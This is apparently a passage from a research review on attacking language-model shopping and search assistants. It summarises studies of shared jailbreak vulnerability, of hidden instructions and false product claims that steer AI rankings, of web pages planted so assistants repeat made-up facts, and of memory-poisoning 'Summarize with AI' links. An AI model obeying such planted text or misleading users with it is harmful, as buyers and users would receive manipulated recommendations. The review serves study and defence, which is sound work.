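| Eight models, break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The two teachers had different effects. DeepSeek-R1's outputs hardly changed the number of attacks for the pool of six but cut it by a quarter for the pool of eight. Claude's outputs then cut it by 44% for the pool of six and by only 6% for the pool of eight. If sharing a teacher had a general effect, it would presumably have been more consistent.

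The researchers also measured both kinds of robustness in a third pool, of ten small models, as the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs. The systemic measure for 85% of the pool fell earlier than the models' individual robustness, and by more (15.0% compared with 5.3%). Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were becoming vulnerable to the same attacks as well as individually weaker.

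The search used the output probabilities of every model in the pool, which an attacker often can't get from hosted models. The attacks were jailbreaks, not misleading listings.

### Could weaker refusals explain the fall?

Training on a teacher's outputs might simply have made each model more likely to answer harmful requests. The paper's scoring rule makes this a serious possibility, because a model that gives a harmful answer to the original request counts as broken without any attack and so no longer adds to the number of attacks needed.

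Suppose six models each fall only to a different attack, so an attacker needs six attacks. If training then makes two of the models answer the harmful request without any attack, the attacker needs only four. Every model was already breakable, so individual robustness hasn't changed, and no two models have acquired a common weakness. Weaker refusals could therefore explain some or all of the gap between 15.0% and 5.3% in the small pool.

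A single model that no attack breaks can have an even larger effect. If one attack breaks five of six models and nothing breaks the sixth, the value for the whole pool is 1, as though the attacker needed six attacks. If training weakens the sixth model enough for a second attack to break it, the value drops to 2/6.

The appendix shows that the two larger pools started from different kinds of models. One started from six models with no safety training, so they had few refusals to lose. But such models often fail to answer requests properly, and training on a chat model's outputs may have taught them to give fuller answers, including harmful ones. The other pool started from eight models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason through problems, so they probably had more refusals to lose. Unlike Tan and colleagues, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues don't report how often the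 models refused with no attack added. Their graphs also show a "singleton-completed" count that the paper never defines.

Changes in training data can have effects this large. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the average vulnerability of one group of models ranged from 0.25 to 0.49, depending on the choice of safety data.

Better evidence of shared weaknesses comes from a smaller experiment by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues on classifiers that read handwritten digits. They trained 20 different classifiers on one teacher's labels. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of them fell substantially, while the success rate against single classifiers hardly changed. These classifiers have no refusals that training could remove, and each counted as broken only if an altered image changed its answer, so none could fail without an attack. But all 20 also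 trained on the same 240,000 images, which may have made them alike no matter where the labels came from.

A fairer test on language models would use only requests that every model refuses before and after training. It would also need a second pool in which each model learned from a different teacher for the same length of time. If the number of attacks fell further in the pool that shared one teacher, weaker refusals alone would probably not explain the difference.

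## Experiments on manipulating product recommendations and search answers

When a shopper asks an AI assistant for a good saucepan, a search system usually retrieves a short list of pages or listings. A language model then reads these and the question, and recommends some of the products. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) calls this model the re-ranker. The kitchen shops' ordering agents do much the same with suppliers' listings.

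In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024), the model's input contains standing instructions, a line of data for each product, and the customer's question. A seller writes only part of one line, but the model reads all the lines together, so one seller's description can change how it ranks every product. This works only if the search system retrieves the listing. Most of the experiments skip retrieval and give the model the seller's text directly, so they overstate what the seller of an obscure product could achieve.

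A seller can use four kinds of text:

- An honest rewrite keeps the facts and changes the presentation, for example by putting a pan's diameter first.
- A persuasive falsehood changes the facts, for example by claiming that the pan works on induction hobs when it doesn't.
- A hidden instruction tells the model what to recommend, often in lettering too small or pale for people to notice.
- A machine-optimized string is text that a program has selected for its effect on a model, and it is often gibberish.

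Generative engine optimization means editing text so that language models rank or cite it more favourably. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026) credits the idea to Aggarwal and colleagues, who changed how sources were presented and raised their visibility in AI answers by up to 40%.

### The first experiments

Kumar and Lakkaraju gave Llama-2, Meta's open-weight model, data on ten invented coffee machines and asked it for affordable ones. It almost never recommended one of the machines, which was priced at $199. They then used GCG, a white-box search method, to build a string for that machine's listing. After 100 rounds of search, the model listed the machine first.

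When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the products, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of 200 runs. For an $89 machine that usually came second, a string built for one product order lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the products during the search for strings produced much more reliable ones. But Kumar and Lakkaraju built and tested all the strings on Llama-2, so the experiment isn't evidence about other models.

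In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) attacked commercial products. They put up web pages for invented cameras, some with hidden instructions, and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot for a recommendation. The attack made one camera 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as a comparable rival. Without the attack, Bing had always recommended both, so the difference came from Bing recommending the rival less often. Against real brands such as Nikon, the attack raised an invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

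Nestaas and colleagues also attacked the search engine Perplexity and the way Claude 3 and GPT-4 choose between plugins, which are outside services that a model can call. The models were up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a plugin with a manipulated description as a comparable one. Wildly exaggerated claims were enough, without any instructions to the model, but ordinary praise wasn't.

These results show that several companies' products had the same kind of weakness in 2024, but they don't show that one text could manipulate them all. The researchers also told the search engines to look on a particular website, which ensured that the engines found their pages.

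### Fifteen methods on the same test

Early studies each used their own products, prompts and scoring, so nobody could compare their methods. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, ran 15 methods on the same 729 products and other items, in lists of seven to ten. They gave every model the same ranking prompt, shuffled each list into ten orders and took the item's median rank. Their measure is:

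rank gain = (rank before − rank after) / (length of list − 1)

An item that moves from last to first scores 1. The table gives the average gain for some of the methods.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box search, run on Llama | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.096 |
| General rewrite | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.082 |
| Rewrite that adds quotations | 0.105 | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.071 |
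| One persuasive addition, no search | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| Optimized string (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| Optimized string (RAF) | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

In the black-box search, one model proposes additions to the description, and the program tests them on the ranking model and develops the best ones further. The average gain on Llama was 0.179, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten. The search moved 24% of the items to first place.

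The additions found on Llama also worked on models from other companies, keeping 89% of their gain on Qwen, all of it on Mistral and 54% on GPT-4o-mini. No method had much effect on GPT-4o-mini, so its lower figure probably reflects a general resistance to manipulation. The methods ranked in much the same order on all four models, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but all four models are small and older.

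The optimized strings did badly even on Llama, although the programs that built them had access to Llama's parameters. Those programs didn't have access to the ranking prompt, whereas the black-box search tested its text under that prompt. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of access to the parameters from the benefit of access to the prompt. A fairer test would build the strings with the ranking prompt.

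A further check suggests that the prompt and scoring strongly affect the measured gain. One set of StealthRank strings gained an average of 0.25 on Llama with the method's own evaluation script, but only 0.05 with the shared one. The scripts differ in the chat format, the layout of the list and the wording of the query, and only the shared one takes the median over ten orderings. Nimase and colleagues didn't test these differences one at a time, so some of the drop may come from the scoring. Still, two shops that use the same model with different prompts might not be vulnerable to the same string. A well-written sales pitch, however, could work even at shops with different models.

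Nimase and colleagues also tested a cross-encoder, a smaller type of ranking model that scores each product separately instead of comparing the whole list, and it responded differently. Adding quotations lowered an item's rank, with an average gain of −0.103. But the additions from the black-box search still raised it, with a gain of 0.129, so switching to a cross-encoder would stop only some of the attacks.

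An attacker may not need to know the model or the prompt. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker infers a likely prompt from a recommender's public behaviour and trains a stand-in model to imitate the recommender. The attacker then uses the stand-in to rewrite a product's text and create fake customer histories.

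### False claims about what the buyer needs

A higher rank harms the buyer only if the product is a poor choice. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this harm directly. They wrote 600 shopping requests for products such as baby monitors, office chairs and meeting software, and used ChatGPT's shopping tool to collect products and web sources. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged which products met each buyer's requirements, and people checked a sample of 60 cases.

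For each request, the researchers picked three products that weren't the best choice. For each product, GPT-5.5 rewrote one source that the seller would control, while every other source stayed truthful. In one example, a seller claims on its page that the cheapest plan for a piece of software includes a feature, but according to the pricing page it doesn't. As a control, GPT-5.5 also wrote a truthful version in the same format.

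The table shows how often the product reached the model's top three, averaged over eight realistic kinds of attack.

| Model | Truthful rewrite | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B (Alibaba) | 8.1% | 78.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B (Mistral) | 12.7% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is much larger than the other three models but did only slightly better. Under attack, its first choice broke one of the buyer's firm requirements 73.4% of the time, up from 23.0% with the truthful rewrite.

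GPT-5.5 didn't tune the texts to any of the four models, so this is strong evidence that one text can mislead several. Wen and colleagues report averages and not how often the same text succeeded everywhere, but the averages set a minimum. If all four models received the same texts, the share that put the product in every model's top three was at least:

79.6% + 78.3% + 90.9% + 72.6% − 300% = 21.4%

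At least about one false listing in five would succeed at all four shops, even though their models come from four different companies. The share would be 41% if the models' results were unrelated, and it can't exceed 72.6%.

Text could manipulate the models without giving them commands. On Gemma and Qwen, the most effective text was a comparison note that left out the product's flaw and added language that sounded like evidence. Gemma often cited the misleading lines and then failed to identify the flaw. The product reached the top three 92.8% of the time when Gemma missed the flaw, and still did so 58.6% of the time when Gemma identified it.

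The attacker had a large advantage because GPT-5.5 wrote each text around a requirement that the product failed to meet, as if the seller knew what the buyer would ask. A real seller would have to guess, which may be easy for saucepans, since many buyers ask whether a pan works on induction hobs, but harder for products whose buyers have unusual needs.

### Does one writing style work on every model?

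Bagga and colleagues studied sellers who don't know the shopper's question and are supposed to keep to the facts. They turned Reddit posts into 13,746 shopping questions and matched each with ten Amazon listings. A language model rewrote one listing, and each of five models ranked the ten before and after the rewrite. The table gives the average number of places the rewritten listing gained across 2,000 questions.

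| Instruction for the rewrite | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request, written by GPT-5 | +0.41 | +0.65 | +0.13 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Simple request, written by Claude | −0.20 | +0.72 | +0.45 | +0.77 | +1.12 |
| Add questions and answers | −0.14 | +0.02 | −0.17 | +0.10 | +0.46 |
| Use rare words | −0.62 | −0.82 | +0.39 | −0.29 | −0.01 |
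| Sound authoritative | −1.40 | −0.64 | −0.72 | −0.39 | −0.07 |
| Stress advantages, after optimization | +0.11 | +0.40 | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.53 |

None of the 15 styles that Bagga and colleagues wrote by hand helped on all five models, and six hurt on all five. Asking GPT-5 for a better listing, with no advice about style, helped on all five. Which model writes the listing may therefore matter more than which style it uses.

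Bagga and colleagues then had a program improve the 15 style instructions, using feedback from GPT-4.1, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. The instructions converged on similar advice: match what buyers are likely to ask, include relevant keywords, make the text easy to scan and keep the facts. They call this a shared strategy that transfers between models.

But much of the improvement came from making bad instructions less harmful. On GPT-5 and Claude, which the program hadn't used for feedback, most of the improved instructions still left listings slightly lower than the originals. Only two of the 15 helped on all five models, and some of those gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

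Marketing tactics meant for people also affect models unevenly. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, report a test of eight tactics on four models. Only product ratings consistently affected the models much as they affect human buyers. Scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects. Persuasion seems to work more widely in ordinary conversation. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a study of 126,000 conversations in which seven persuasion techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across three developers' models. These figures are pooled, so the effect on any one model could be smaller or larger.

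The honest rewrites in *E-GEO* rarely raised a product by a full place in the ranking, while the false claims in *SafeGEO* put poor products in the top three most of the time. The studies use different measures and models, but a likely reason for the gap is that a false claim tells the model that the product has what the buyer asked for. Any model that treats the claim as true will probably rank the product higher, whoever trained it.

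Models differ in which false claims they act on. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a November test in which nine models made 6,156 simulated shopping trips. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, but Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of trips, Opus made 684, and the other eight models bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. A shop that switched to Opus would therefore have avoided this trap. But an obvious fake is much easier to spot than a plausible false statement about induction hobs.

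### The sellers' prisoner's dilemma

If manipulation works for one seller, its rivals have a reason to copy it. Nestaas and colleagues set up four competing product pages and varied how many of them contained an attack. On both Bing and Perplexity, a seller that wasn't attacking could get more recommendations by attacking too, however many rivals already were. But when all the sellers attacked, they all did worse than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, the model Perplexity was running, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks.

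This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking but both lose if both attack. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, analyses it with two sellers who split a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value, because users trust the answers less. The expected payoffs are:

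- neither seller attacks: *R* = ½ each
- one attacks: *T* = ½ + *p*/2 − *c* for the attacker and *S* = ½ − *p*/2 for the other
- both attack: *Q* = ½ − (1 − β)*p*²/2 − *c* each

Suppose that attacks succeed 80% of the time and cost 0.05, and that the market shrinks by half when both sellers' attacks succeed. Seller A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Seller B refrains | Seller B attacks |
|---|---|---|
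| **Seller A refrains** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.85 |
| **Seller A attacks** | 0.85, 0.10 | 0.29, 0.29 |

Each seller does better by attacking, whether or not the other does, so both attack and each gets 0.29 instead of 0.50. The assumed cost of an attack is plausible, because Hu cites earlier experiments that cost about $15 to $450 to run, and $450 is 0.045 of a market with $10,000 in profit.

Real sellers meet repeatedly, so fear of retaliation might restrain them. Hu first considers sellers who refrain until one of them attacks, after which both attack forever. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Refraining forever is worth *R*/(1 − δ), and attacking first is worth *T* + δ*Q*/(1 − δ). Sellers therefore refrain if:

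δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *Q*)

In the example, the threshold is 0.35/0.56 = 0.625. Sellers who value the next period's profit at 70% of today's will refrain, but those who value it at 60% will attack.

If the same exploit text works on three shops' agents and each shop is worth as much to the seller, the cost per shop drops to about 0.017. The threshold then rises to 0.68, so sellers have to care more about the future to refrain from using the exploit.

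### Why a cap on attack success may not deter sellers

Making attacks fail more often seems like an obvious remedy, but Hu shows that it can backfire. The gain from attacking first, compared with refraining forever, is:

[(1 − δ)*p* − δ(1 − β)*p*² − 2*c*] / [2(1 − δ)]

The first term is the advantage of striking first, and the second is the damage from the fight that follows. With δ = 0.6 and the other values as before, the gain is zero when attacks always succeed. It peaks at 0.042 when they succeed 67% of the time and falls back to zero at 33%.

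If attacks always succeed, the fight is so destructive that sellers have nothing to gain by starting it. A defence that lowers the success rate from 100% to 67% makes the fight less destructive and attacking more attractive. If sellers can choose how strong an attack to use, they will choose the 67% attack, so capping success at 80% changes nothing. To stop them, the cap would have to be 33% or lower.

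This result depends on sellers expecting retaliation. If they don't, the gain from attacking is *p*/2 − *c*, and every reduction in *p* helps. Hu assumes that each seller can see what the other did, but sellers often can't tell whether a rival's page contains hidden text or false claims. Hu acknowledges that poorer information would make restraint harder to sustain. Capping the success of attacks would therefore still help in a market where sellers already attack one another freely.

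### What defences achieve and what they cost

The easiest defence is to warn the model. Bagga and colleagues told their ranking models to identify and demote listings that looked manipulative. They then tested 14 manipulative styles, including fake awards and hidden commands. Listings in the styles that the models flagged most often tended to drop the most places.

The researchers also had a program revise some of the instructions so that listings would rank well without being flagged. One set of instructions originally called for extreme superlatives, and every model flagged all the resulting listings. The revised version called for neutral, factual prose. The models then flagged fewer than 8% of the listings, and the average change in rank on GPT-5 went from −4.14 places to +0.52. Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this warning in place, sellers gain by improving their content rather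 than by manipulating the model.

*SafeGEO* shows the limit of that conclusion. A false claim written in a calm, specific way looks much like improved content, and a model can't detect it from the listing alone. The next table shows how often the attacked product still reached the top three when Wen and colleagues gave the agents different instructions.

| Instruction to the agent | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 | Devstral Small 2 |
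|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Ignore commands found in sources | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Compare claims across all sources | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Require clear support for claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
| List evidence for and against each claim before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |

Ignoring commands hardly helped, because many of the texts contained none. Listing the evidence first helped most, but the product still reached the top three far more often than with a truthful rewrite.

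Wen and colleagues also scored the quality of each agent's top five recommendations from 0 to 100. Listing the evidence raised the score from 68.6 to 74.4 on Gemma and from 63.6 to 77.4 on Qwen, but lowered it from 59.2 to 56.3 on Devstral. Asking the agent only to give reasons and cite sources for its choices worked much worse, cutting Gemma's score to 39.9 and making the attacks more successful on the other two models. These scores come from attacked cases and don't account for the extra computing.

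Filters meant to catch manipulated product descriptions also flag some from honest sellers. Nimase and colleagues tested a list of promotional words and a language model that judged whether a description was written to influence the ranking. The word list flagged 6% of unedited descriptions, and they set the model to flag the same share. The model then caught 74% of rewrites that added statistics but only 10% of those that sounded authoritative. The word list caught 74% of the general rewrites but only 19% of those that added statistics.

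Together, the two filters flagged 10% of unedited descriptions. They removed the entire gain from optimized strings and reduced the gain from each kind of rewrite to 0.046 or less. But when Qwen wrote the additions for the black-box search, they still gained 0.081, down from 0.177. A filter also needs separate tuning for each catalogue. When the researchers set the judge to flag 5% of unedited descriptions in four datasets, it flagged 43% of those in the fifth.

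Some defences, like some attacks, work across different companies' models. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes a defence that builds a library of experience with one model and gives it to another. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time on average when a model used its own library and 7.2% when it used another's. One developer's work could protect its rivals' customers almost as well as its own, but any attack that the library misses might also work on every model that uses it.

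## Manipulated answers in deployed search and shopping assistants

In a live service, unlike in most laboratory tests, the model reads a planted text only if a search system finds it and chooses it over competing pages. If one planted page misleads several companies' assistants, their models may share a weakness, or their search systems may simply have returned the same page.

### An invented protocol

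In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted false information on the public web and monitored ten live assistants, each from a different company. The researchers classify four of them, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, as part of the English-language web and six, including Doubao and DeepSeek, as part of the Chinese-language web.

In March 2026 the researchers asked each assistant 120 questions and recorded which websites it cited. For each assistant, they picked the site it cited most often among those where they could publish. This gave nine sites, because some assistants had the same top site. In April they published three articles on each site, one per topic: a fictitious "Cactus Gravity Protocol" for spacecraft fuel tanks, a fictitious keyboard, and the claim that AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The articles contained made-up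 names and figures that they could look for in later answers.

Within a week, eight of the ten assistants had cited an article about the protocol. Only three cited one about the keyboard, and three cited one about programmers. Qwen cited articles on the other two topics but not on the protocol, and DeepSeek cited none. The table covers answers about the protocol, starting on the day each assistant first cited an article.

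| Assistant | Answers | Cited an article | Repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |

An assistant can cite an article without repeating its false information. Perplexity cited the articles in more than a third of these answers but never repeated an invented detail. Across all three topics and the whole week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

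The assistants may have cited different articles among the nine about the protocol, so these results don't show that one text reached eight companies. Liu and colleagues got better evidence from a follow-up, in which they invented ten more topics, including a snack shop and a toy, and published only three posts about each. For nine of the ten topics, at least one assistant cited a post, and the average topic reached 4.9 assistants. No assistant cited a post about the tenth, a scented storage box, whose name they apparently misread. A fictitious photography project reached eight assistants, so at least three of them must have cited the same post. By the same reasoning, at least two assistants must have cited the same post for eight of the ten topics.

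In another experiment, the researchers published one article about a fictitious backpack on the Chinese site Sohu and asked each assistant five questions. The answers cited the article 24 times. If the researchers asked each question once and counted the article at most once per answer, each assistant cited it at most five times, so assistants from at least five companies cited it.

Invented subjects are easy to dominate because no other pages discuss them. The claim about programmers had plenty of competition. Even after an assistant first cited one of those articles, an average of only 3.5% of its answers repeated an invented detail. A supplier writing about saucepans would face similar competition.

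Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing service $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The service published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and an hour later Doubao cited one and repeated its invented details. One purchase shows that such services can work, but not how often they do or whether a campaign typically reaches several assistants. The researchers reported their findings to all ten companies. Six of the assistants' developers, including OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, acknowledged the report and said they would take it into account.

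### Hoaxes that several assistants repeated

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on a personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then credited Germain with this talent, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* adds that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, could also be made to spread such lies. One page therefore misled products from two companies. According to Gizmodo, almost nobody was searching for the subject, so the page had little competition.

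An earlier hoax affected assistants from more companies. In 2024 a researcher, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, posted two fake papers about an invented eye condition, bixonimania, one of which stated that "this entire paper is made up". ThePrint reports that within weeks, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT were treating the condition as real. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so Copilot and ChatGPT may have failed for the same reason. Gemini and Perplexity had different developers.

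The assistants' answers changed after Osmanovic Thunström revealed the hoax, according to NDTV. But Futurism reports that ChatGPT's answers were still inconsistent in 2026. It called the condition probably made up on one occasion and gave a different answer on another.

Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test in which an invented brand's official website contradicted an article on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. Five products from four companies (Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode) used the article over the website and repeated its false claims about the brand's founder and location. Another assistant made nothing up but never used the brand's website either, so it may have avoided the error because it didn't find the pages, not because it evaluated them better.

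A satirical paper described "Kyloren syndrome", a made-up condition named after a Star Wars character. The Decoder reports that Google presented the syndrome as real, Perplexity didn't cite the paper, and ChatGPT recognised it as satire. Google and ChatGPT both found the paper, so they differed in how they interpreted it. Perplexity's answer doesn't show whether its search missed the paper or its model left it out.

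These demonstrations can't show how often hoaxes spread, because failed hoaxes rarely make the news. Asking each assistant once is also unreliable. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a test by the marketing agency Fractl in which about half of the recommended brands changed when the researchers repeated a question. Two assistants can therefore give different answers by chance, even if they are equally easy to mislead.

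### Fake shops in shopping answers

In September 2026 the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, including Lululemon and Le Creuset. It collected 6,795 answers and checked them for shops that impersonated brands, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a fraudster could take over (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*).

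Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, including answers that warned about the site. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended shopping there, 34% mentioned it without comment, and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers with a risky site.

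Questions about international delivery and regional websites produced risky sites 16% of the time. Sometimes the assistants made up a regional shop that the brand didn't have, an ordinary error that can happen without planted text. Smaller brands were also about twice as likely as famous ones to have risky sites in the answers.

Podqi has a commercial interest in these findings. According to Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion*, Podqi sells brands a service that finds counterfeits and fake shops and helps remove them. It also chose the questions, and the study doesn't show how many real shoppers visited a risky site or lost money.

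We can't tell from the published percentages whether the same fake shop reached all three assistants. If Podqi divided its questions evenly, each assistant gave 2,265 answers, of which about 340 were risky for Perplexity, 181 for ChatGPT and 91 for Gemini. The number of questions on which all three failed could then be anywhere from 0 to 91, and would be about one if their failures were unrelated. A count of shared failures, with the web addresses involved, would be much more informative than the separate rates.

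The overall share of risky answers fell from 12% in Podqi's first round to 7% in the second. Google and OpenAI told reporters that they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity cited its results in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate.

TechSpot's *PSA* (June 2026), which covers only ChatGPT, reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned shops in the assistant's answers, including copies of the shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley. The retailer had gone into administration in January and no longer had its own website, so the clones had no official site to compete with. OpenAI said it had removed the fake sites from its search index. This protects ChatGPT's users without any change to the model, but it would protect a rival's customers only if the rival used the same index.

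### Instructions hidden in links

Some companies try to influence assistants without relying on search. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stored this in its memory, it could favour the company in later conversations. Microsoft calls the technique AI recommendation poisoning.

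Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and many could have used ready-made tools to add the buttons. Microsoft lists Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok among the assistants that accept prompts from links.

The figures count all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported problems in Copilot. Microsoft has an interest in the subject because it sells security software and runs one of the assistants.

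This method depends mainly on two features of the assistant's scaffold, which accepts prompts from links and keeps memories between conversations. Rivals that offer both features may be exposed even if their models are unrelated. A shop's ordering agent that has no lasting memory would avoid this problem even if it used the same model as a vulnerable assistant.

### What the assistants might have in common

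Shared models are only one possible reason why planted web pages mislead several assistants. The assistants may use the same search index, favour the same websites, or run on different models that are equally likely to accept confidently written text. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, changing only the model wouldn't stop an agent from finding the same misleading page.

**A shared search index.** In LLMrefs' *I invented a fake word to prove you can influence AI search*, ChatGPT described the word as made up until Google had indexed a page defining it, and then cited that page. A single trial can't show whether ChatGPT used Google's results or its own system found the page in the same few days.

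The timing in Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that the ten assistants didn't all rely on one index. Doubao cited an article about the protocol on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days to build up citations. After the researchers deleted their articles on day 11, Doubao kept citing them until observation ended on day 15. However, services that share an index can also differ in timing if they refresh their stored copies at different times or filter the results differently.

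The average pair of assistants shared only about six or seven of their 20 most-cited sites, but Google AI and Grok shared eight of their top ten. All ten assistants cited SMZDM, a Chinese shopping site. Some also cited their owners' sites unusually often. For example, Wenxin, which belongs to Baidu, cited Baidu's sites 13.7 times as often as the other assistants did.

To test whether the choice of site matters, Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of similar articles about five obscure travel destinations. They put one article of each pair on a site that assistants often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers first. At best, a less-cited site needed 20 posts before any assistant picked one up, and 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site produced no citations within a week. Germain's page was also on a personal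 site but succeeded, so an often-cited site isn't always necessary.

Assistants may give manipulated answers because they tend to accept confident text. Ahrefs' test points to this cause, because several assistants accepted an article's claims over the brand's own website. Wen and colleagues' laboratory experiment provides stronger evidence, since false product claims usually worked on all four companies' models. But the models may have learned this tendency from similar training data, so it may not be entirely separate from what they have in common.

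### Why the answers alone can't settle it

Outsiders usually see an assistant's answer and its citations, but not the pages that the search system found and the model ignored. Suppose that each of two assistants reads a planted page half the time, and believes it 80% of the time after reading it. Each assistant then repeats the false claim in 40% of its answers. The chance that both repeat it depends on what they share:

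- nothing: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%
- a model that believes the page either in both assistants or in neither: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20%
- identical search results, with unrelated models: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%

Unrelated models would also produce a figure of 20% if their search systems both found the page 31% of the time, rather than the 25% expected by chance. An observer who measured 20% might therefore wrongly conclude that the assistants shared a model.

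A better comparison would change one part at a time. Researchers could test the models by saving the pages that one assistant retrieved and giving them to several models with search turned off. They could test the search index by running one model with two search systems. They could test the effect of the site by publishing matched articles on a site that only one assistant favours and on a site that both favour, and the effect of style by using confident and cautious versions of the same false claim.

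Each test would need a comparison page without the false claim, and each question would need to be asked repeatedly because answers vary by chance. The companies that run the assistants are best placed to run these tests because they can check in their logs whether a model read the planted page.

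## Similar agents in markets: simulations and official assessments

If a planted web page misleads two shopping assistants, one shopper's loss usually does not affect the other's. In a financial market, traders who make the same mistake also move the price at which they all trade, so the joint damage can exceed the sum of the losses each would have suffered alone.

Suppose 100 traders each buy or sell ten shares. If each decides by tossing a coin, purchases and sales mostly cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of 10 × √100 = 100 shares. If they all buy, the imbalance is 1,000 shares. If the price changes in proportion to the imbalance, it moves ten times as far when they all buy.

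The cost to the buyers rises even faster. If an order for *Q* shares pushes the price up steadily by *kQ*, the buyer pays about half of that increase on the average share:

overpayment = ½*kQ*²

Suppose a false report makes one firm buy shares, and it overpays by €1,000 because its order raises the price. Three such firms that buy at different times, with the price recovering in between, overpay by €3,000 in total. If they buy together, *Q* is three times as large and they overpay by €9,000 in total. The sellers gain what the buyers lose, so an attacker who already owned the shares could profit.

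Markets had problems with similar agents before language models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2010 Flash Crash, trading algorithms with similar rules acted in step and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 share index lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

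### Seven models and 64 trading scenarios

Ross and colleagues first tested whether language models trade alike for reasons other than a wrong price. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions, and averaged each model's answers over five tries. They then fitted a straight line for each model to predict its order from the gap, and kept the difference between the actual and predicted orders. If the line predicts that a model will buy 20 shares and it buys 26, the difference is 6.

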